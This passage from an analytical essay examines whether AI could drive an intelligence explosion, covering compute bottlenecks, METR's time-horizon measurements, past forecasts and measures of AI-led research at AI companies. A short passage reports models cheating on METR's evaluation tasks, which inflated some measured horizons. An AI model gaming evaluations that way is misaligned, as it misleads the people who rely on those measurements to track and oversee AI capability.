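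Economist Benjamin Jones takes a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The remaining dispute is about the strength of the bottlenecks in AI research.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If progress depends on experiments, millions of artificial researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting.

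How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and researchers who are short of chips can compensate by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding researchers without adding chips eventually achieves almost nothing.

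When σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but its effect is reduced. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input at a leading company. If the supply of chips is fixed, this cuts r to a third of its estimated value. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. The last row of the table above shows the effect of such a cut on the worked example.

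If labour and computing power are complements, adding labour alone can speed up progress only up to a ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, describes a case where σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula and progress is proportional to research input, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 512 for a σ of 0.9 but only 2 for a σ of 0.5.

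Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they could examine how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. They fitted two versions of the model.

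| What labour combines with | Estimated σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All research computing power | 2.58 | r above 1 |
| Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | ideas must get easier to find |

In the version that uses all research computing power, the companies bought far more of it as it became cheaper, as one would expect if it were a good substitute for labour. The version that uses frontier experiments accounts for the growth of the models. Although each calculation became cheaper, the cost of an experiment on the scale of the latest model rose faster than wages. The companies kept spending on computing power anyway, which suggests that they could not do without it. The estimate of σ in this version is negative, which is impossible in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour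 without extra experiments adds nothing.

Neither version is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The more optimistic version has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ. Instead, σ changed drastically. The optimistic version's σ also drops to 0.89, below the threshold, when they compute the price of computing power differently as a check.

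Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. This helps if small experiments are informative, but not if researchers must test ideas at the scale of the largest models. Better software makes the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same factor, so the number of full-scale tests that fit on the available chips stays the same.

The dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Chan and colleagues note, however, that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. In Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, a fixed skill at extrapolation would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because it would multiply the number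 of useful experiments only once. The AI systems doing the research would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling the matter by experiment, for example by giving researchers random computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Until someone does this on a large enough scale, an estimated r above 1 is weak evidence for an explosion with fixed hardware.

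### Training time and data

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. The main training run of a leading model can last three months or more. In the worked example, the third doubling takes less than three months and the ninth takes 16 days, so that pace is impossible if every doubling requires a full-length run.

Developers can work around the time it takes to train a new model by improving an existing one with further training and better tools, or by using more efficient methods that reach a given level of ability in a shorter run. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, says that validation could require more resources as systems improve, and that a bigger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner. As Ord showed, any fixed minimum on generation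 time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it still allows very fast growth.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, developers have got around the shortage by letting models learn from their own successful attempts.

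Much of AI research also allows such quick checks, while biology often doesn't. A shortage of data might therefore make the loop's gains uneven rather than stop the loop, producing systems that are superb at AI research but only good at medicine. That would be runaway growth in research ability, but it might fall short of the general intelligence that the singularity hypothesis requires.

### Tasks that resist automation

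All the calculations with r assume full automation. If people still have to do some of the work, they become the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this shortage of human labour alongside shortages of computing power for experiments, for training and for running the artificial researchers.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better AI. Artificial researchers need less computing power to run, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. When that share halves, a fixed human staff can spend twice as much time on each remaining task. Because research needs all the tasks, the weaker effect determines whether growth explodes. Human labour limits progress if AI keeps getting more efficient but never learns the last few tasks, and computing power limits it if AI can do every task but never becomes more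 efficient.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more optimistic that such obstacles can be overcome. They model an economy in which progress in one sector, such as software, makes research in others, such as hardware, more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. This holds even when some tasks can only be done by humans, if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

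This counters the claim that a few hard-to-automate tasks must always stop an explosion. They still might, depending on how quickly automation reaches them, and there are no data on which tasks will prove hardest. The six-year figure describes growth to infinity, which requires generation times that shrink towards zero. The simulation includes hardware and money from the wider economy, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce an explosion.

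### How many researchers can work at once?

If full automation arrives, the AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for what would take a person up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. This figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

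The standard model implies that a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress in any length of time, however short. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. He imagines a factory that wants to double its productivity. It will not succeed within ten minutes, however many engineers it hires, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

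AI research has the same problem in two forms. Many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating one another's work. Artificial researchers have an advantage in this because they can share code and experiment logs without years of education, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

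He therefore adds a factor that he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. The outcome depends on how fast it improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of the workforce, the usual model holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being developed, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
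- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

Trammell therefore regards an r above 1 as necessary but not sufficient for an explosion with fixed inputs. His argument is mostly theoretical, and he still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work.

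### Must it end, or must it end early?

Even without these bottlenecks, growth would meet physical limits. Thorstad uses Moore's law as a warning. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. He concludes that any path to better AI will eventually hit limits that are hard to get around.

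Chan and colleagues agree that, for this reason, r must eventually fall below 1. But the singularity hypothesis does not require endless growth, so the objection succeeds only if the limits are close. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect growth to end, but few to expect it to end before machines are far beyond the human level.

His examples also concern hardware, whereas a software-driven explosion would run on existing chips. Its size would depend on how much more AI developers could get out of a given amount of computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that this efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before reaching effective limits. At the recent growth rate of AI training, about tenfold a year from hardware and software together, that equals 6 to 16 years of progress.

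In the worked example, the pace becomes ten times faster after efficiency has risen about 360-fold, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. If Forethought's range is right, limits on software would not prevent this speed-up. If efficiency could rise only 100-fold, the pace would peak at six times today's. But the range is an assumption, and nobody has measured how much further efficiency can rise. Returns would probably also decline gradually as efficiency approached its limit, so acceleration would stop well before progress did.

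### Does the claim need extraordinary evidence?

Thorstad's remaining demand is for extraordinary evidence to support an extraordinary claim. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Suppose someone initially gives the singularity hypothesis a 1 percent chance, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The chance rises to only about 9 percent.

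The rule is sound, but the result depends on the starting figure, which Thorstad bases on how unusual the hypothesis's required growth rates are. Exponential growth is not that unusual. By his own count, the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years. Accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is much rarer, and world population, the best-known example, stopped accelerating in the 1960s. His demand is therefore reasonable for the singularity hypothesis, but it does little to weaken a claim of rapid growth or of a single tenfold speed-up.

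Thorstad lists the need for extraordinary evidence as a reason for scepticism separate from diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits. This risks counting the same doubts twice. If those obstacles are why the hypothesis seemed unlikely in the first place, they cannot lower its probability again.

The existing estimates of r do not meet Thorstad's standard. They could easily come out above 1 even if the true value with fixed computing power were below it, so they should persuade a sceptic only a little. But Thorstad thinks the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and his objections do not justify that much confidence. Whether they succeed depends on quantities nobody has measured well, above all how much an artificial researcher can learn from a small experiment.

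## What does the narrower claim say, and how well is it supported?

The case for an explosion depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, but much of what people say about AI progress doesn't need them. From weakest to strongest, the claims are:

1. AI capability on a named measure has risen fast.
2. It will go on rising fast until a named date.
3. The rate of growth is itself rising.
4. AI's own work is one cause of the acceleration.
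5. The acceleration sustains itself, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.
6. It lasts through several orders of magnitude.
7. It breaks human history.

The rapid-growth claim consists of the first two, and some people add the third. The singularity hypothesis goes to the end of the list.

A stronger claim does not always require the ones before it. Exponential growth that lasted long enough might cause a break in human history without any acceleration, roughly as in Kurzweil's singularity. So someone can doubt that AI progress will ever sustain itself and still expect an upheaval.

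### How METR builds the time horizon

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems. It introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours is one that METR expects to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization arrives at the figure:

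- METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took.
- An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the humans. Software scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
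- METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

The curve has the form

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points imply that b is about 0.81. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 98 percent chance on a one-minute task, 26 percent on an eight-hour task and 9 percent on a task that takes a full working week. Its 99 percent horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish horizons at that level, because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

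The horizon measures how hard a task is, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human testers start without knowing the project. A two-hour horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, which someone familiar with the code might do much faster.

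### Doubling times and the ceiling

METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged its set of tasks and removed some flawed ones. With the new set, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, almost the same as with the old one. For models since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131, so changing the tasks alone made recent progress look a quarter faster. Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every three months.

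These doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, the whole line shifts on a logarithmic graph, but its slope, which determines the doubling time, stays the same. The slope could be wrong if METR assigned stronger testers to the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

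METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and since May 2026 METR has called measurements above that length unreliable. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein, who stressed that the measurement was very noisy.

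Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. Metavert reports that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement.

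The claim that capability has risen fast holds despite all of this. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take people seconds, and that they now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. An error of a factor of two or three would be small compared with that change.

### A thousandfold in thirty months

A three-month doubling time is extraordinary even if it stays constant. At that rate, a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, or 30 months. The table compares this with slower rates, including Thorstad's two examples of exponential growth. The last column applies each rate to a starting horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, assuming 2,000 working hours per year.

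| Growth rate | Time for a thousandfold rise | Horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | almost 350 years | 12.6 hours |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years | 27 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 5 years 10 months | 5 working weeks |
| Doubling every 131 days | 3 years 7 months | 6½ working months |
| Doubling every 3 months | 2 years 6 months | almost 4 working years |

METR has published the last three doubling times for the same measure, and their forecasts differ widely after little more than two years. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations under which AI would automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The 131-day doubling time fits that date well, while the original seven-month trend would not reach projects of that length by then.

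This is also why people easily mistake rapid growth for a singularity. Anyone living through the scenario in the last row would see software go from doing a day and a half of work to doing several years of work in 28 months, even though the growth rate stayed constant.

### Is the rate itself rising?

Other measures also show faster progress than before, but they disagree about when it sped up and by how much.

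| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | doubles in 7 months | doubles in 3 months since 2024 | 2.3 times as fast |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model of any company | steady until mid-to-late 2024 | steady since then | about twice as fast |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's best model | steady until late 2025 | steady since then | about twice as fast |
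| OpenAI's pretraining loss | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year since February 2026 | 7.1 times as fast |
| Index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark | steady | steady | none |

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark is useful only until models get nearly everything right, so the index combines many benchmarks to place all models on one scale. Like an IQ score, the index has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" means only that the best score now rises by twice as many points a year as before.

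Epoch AI dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Within the same few months, developers let models compute for longer on each problem and relied more on reinforcement learning after the main training run. The one Epoch AI measure that didn't speed up, WeirdML V2, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress on that measure continued at its earlier pace.

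*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments by a pseudonymous writer, breaks the index down by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and then took the lead. Each company therefore doubled its pace once. The best score is not now rising four times as fast as before 2024, as it would be if the industry had doubled its pace twice.

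If the rate of growth rises once and then holds steady, growth is still exponential, with p equal to 1. Growth is super-exponential only if the rate keeps rising. METR fitted both an exponential and a hyperbola to its horizon data from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The doubling time has shortened since, but a single step in 2024 would explain that as well as continuous acceleration would. Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady.

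More recently, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's own work probably accounts for most of the gain, while nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did.

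### The loss curve

The most dramatic sign of acceleration is OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the fragment that comes next. It is the logarithm of the perplexity, which expresses the model's uncertainty as a number of options. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely fragments.

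In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year before the break and is falling by about 14 percent a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

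Much of the contrast comes from how flat the earlier line is. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. AI still improved in those years through reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and does not show up in this measure. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

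In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. Greg Brockman of OpenAI similarly described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and it will flatten when the backlog runs out. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, which seems fair, since it relies only on what was already publicly known.

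The break may also be partly an artefact, a possibility Ord has raised. Mowshowitz doubts it but concedes that the set of test text was small, and that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into fragments, which can affect the scores.

If models had begun to improve seven times as fast, other measures should have risen faster too. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's own capability index did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. On 5 December, METR suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better base model could fail to show up in the indices. Anthropic has since published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026),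 calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Together, the data support one clear acceleration since 2024, by a factor of about two, but not yet a rate that keeps rising.

### Proofs that no benchmark contained

Developers can't train for an open problem in mathematics the way they can for a benchmark, whose contents they roughly know, because nobody has the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The next month OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimization.

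These results show that AI progress extends beyond better test scores. They are little help in measuring the rate of progress, however, because famous problems have no common unit of difficulty from which to calculate a doubling time.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check a proof. Reinforcement learning works well there, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. A checker also makes unreliable systems useful. If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will find. By contrast, an engineer who maintains a live banking system can't try 500 changes and keep the one that works.

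METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is more like these tasks than like proving a theorem.

### How forecasts have fared

The claim that growth will continue to a named date is a forecast, and earlier forecasts of AI progress can now be checked against results. The simplest extends METR's original trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. Starting from o3's horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025, the trend predicts 2 hours 17 minutes for August, exactly what METR measured for GPT-5 that month. It predicts about four hours for February 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a very wide interval whose lower end was above five. The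 trend was therefore right for the first few months and then too slow, although METR changed its tasks in January 2026, which makes the second comparison less exact.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. The forecast allowed for some acceleration, but by March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it already felt "much too conservative".

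Others expected too much progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress that year had been only somewhat faster than before.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed super-exponential growth in the time horizon. Its record so far is mixed. Commenters in tdo's thread noted in August 2025 that its curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was then 25 minutes. The best 50 percent horizon at the turn of the year was about five hours, and 80 percent horizons are several times shorter, so the scenario missed by a wide margin. It also predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, by the end of August 2025,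 when the best score was about 75 percent. But Mowshowitz argues that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic puts AI research several months ahead of the scenario. Because a forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, it helps to name the measure in advance.

Formal panels have done worse, predicting slower progress than occurred. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate prediction). In its 2025 review, the institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

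Forecasts that extended recent trends have a better record than forecasts of a slowdown, and there is little support for forecasts of a specific curve that steepens. All these forecasts looked only months or a few years ahead, so they can't show whether the same trends will hold over a decade.

### Gains that do not transfer

Critics of the time horizon mostly accept the measurements but doubt that they describe real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can score. The news outlet Transformer emphasizes this in *Against the METR graph*, which notes that no model in the original paper scored above 30 percent on the messier half of the tasks. METR itself found that performance drops substantially when people judge all of an agent's work, not just whether it passes automatic tests.

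The best evidence for this objection comes from inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do on the companies' own work. At 80 percent success, the horizons inferred from the models' capability scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The best model available on 1 September had an inferred horizon of 26.7 hours. By Naam's ratios, OpenAI's internal horizon was then about 12 minutes and Google's about 9.

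This gap is large, but its effect on the rapid-growth claim depends on whether it stays constant. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings. At three months per doubling, the time horizon on real work would reach any given level about 15 months after the benchmark horizon did, and it would grow just as fast. METR found a similar pattern across fields, where horizons varied greatly but the trends were similarly exponential.

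Naam, however, finds that the gap between benchmark results and capability on real research work is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If that continues, forecasts based on the benchmark will overestimate AI's capability on real research work.

Naam's comparison also calls for caution. He compared the internal results with horizons estimated from a capability index, not with horizons METR had measured, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Four months is also a short period. And he acknowledges the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If a quarter of them were, no system could succeed at 80 percent of the tasks, and the 80 percent horizon would hardly move even as the models improved. The internal data are still the most relevant anyone has published, and they make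 it unsafe to treat a METR horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a job.

### Growth bought with money

Another objection, made by the forum commenter Popst, is that the acceleration is temporary because companies are scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point and cannot afford to keep doing so. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of a company's computing power, increasing it tenfold raises the total computing bill by only 9 percent. Once it uses half, another tenfold increase would multiply the bill by 5.5. Reinforcement learning can therefore grow much faster than the total budget for a while, but afterwards only as fast as the budget.

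On this account, the horizon's doubling time should lengthen again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. METR's November update found no such slowdown, but the account gives no date for one, and rising budgets could delay it.

Companies can also get better scores by spending more to let a model compute for longer on each task. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that this explains most of the recent gains. A reader there proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon. A person costs about twice as much for a task that takes twice as long, so an AI system's cost can double along with its horizon without making it more expensive relative to human labour. If the cost doubles faster, a system may be able to do a month-long project but cost more than an employee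 doing the same work.

Both versions of the objection concern how long capability can keep rising. They don't weaken the claim that it has risen, because that claim is about what AI can do, however expensive it is. A forecast for mid-2028 depends on budgets and methods sustaining the current pace for about another year and a half, or six doublings. Continuing the same three-month doubling time to the end of 2034 would take 32 doublings, a more than four-billion-fold increase.

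## Is AI speeding up its own development, and could that sustain itself?

AI systems already do part of AI research, which makes a three-month doubling time easier to keep up. People disagree about how much this speeds up progress, and whether progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computing power. AI could do most of a company's research and speed it up only a little, or it could double the pace of progress without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

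### Why a large share of the work can mean a small speed-up

If a team that completes 100 research projects a year gives AI agents another 35 that it never had time for, AI would lead 26 percent of the 135 projects, and the team would complete 35 percent more projects than before. But people tend to do the most promising projects first, so the extra ones may be worth much less, and the team's useful discoveries might rise by only 10 percent.

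Discoveries are also only one source of better AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. Making researchers nine times as fast then makes algorithmic progress only three times as fast, the square root of nine. Capability also grows through larger training runs. If better algorithms and larger training runs each used to account for half of that growth, and training runs keep growing at their old rate, overall progress is (3 + 1)/2, or two, times as fast as before.

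| Speed of researchers | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

These figures apply when the speed-up first arrives. As researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, they need an ever larger speed-up to maintain the new pace.

### What the companies measure

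Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent in the first quarter. Chan and colleagues describe the AI-led share as work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so it is too high if they tend to overrate AI's contribution. The estimate also measures the amount of work, not its value, as with the 135 projects. The steep rise is more informative than the level because a constant bias in the ratings could not have produced it.

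By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Li and colleagues' summary of the company's September report. This measure counts how long agents run, regardless of what they achieve. An agent running an experiment with a bug in it counts as much as one that spends the same time finding a better training method. OpenAI noted that it had also added computing power over the period, and that people still had to steer the research. Li and colleagues therefore treat the number as an operational indicator, not an estimate of effective research labour.

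OpenAI also reports that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, a figure quoted in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The share must have been at most 1 percent at the start, so part of the growth reflects a low base.

Code output has grown faster than anyone believes research has. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as at the earlier level, but warns that this overstates the gain in productivity. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reports that the company's securities filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

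Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate how the eightfold increase affects research output. In one simple model, coding makes up a fixed share of research effort. If that share is a third and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Kwa concluded that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled output per researcher at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. The conclusion holds only if new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI writes two lines where a person would have written one, output in the simple model rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

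Writing code is the part of research that AI took over first. Choosing what to try next matters more for the feedback loop, because a bad choice wastes time and chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement on the next step 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Agreement is a limited measure, since the researcher may have been wrong.

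### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows how much faster AI itself is improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found roughly a doubling. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

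METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of its apparent acceleration an artefact, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks.

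Larger training runs are another possible explanation for the acceleration, but only if training compute began growing faster. It had been growing four- to fivefold a year across the industry since 2010, so steady growth was already part of the earlier pace of progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers, who had Anthropic's internal compute figures, are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

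That weakens nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. It doesn't rule the suggestion out, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning without using more in total. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

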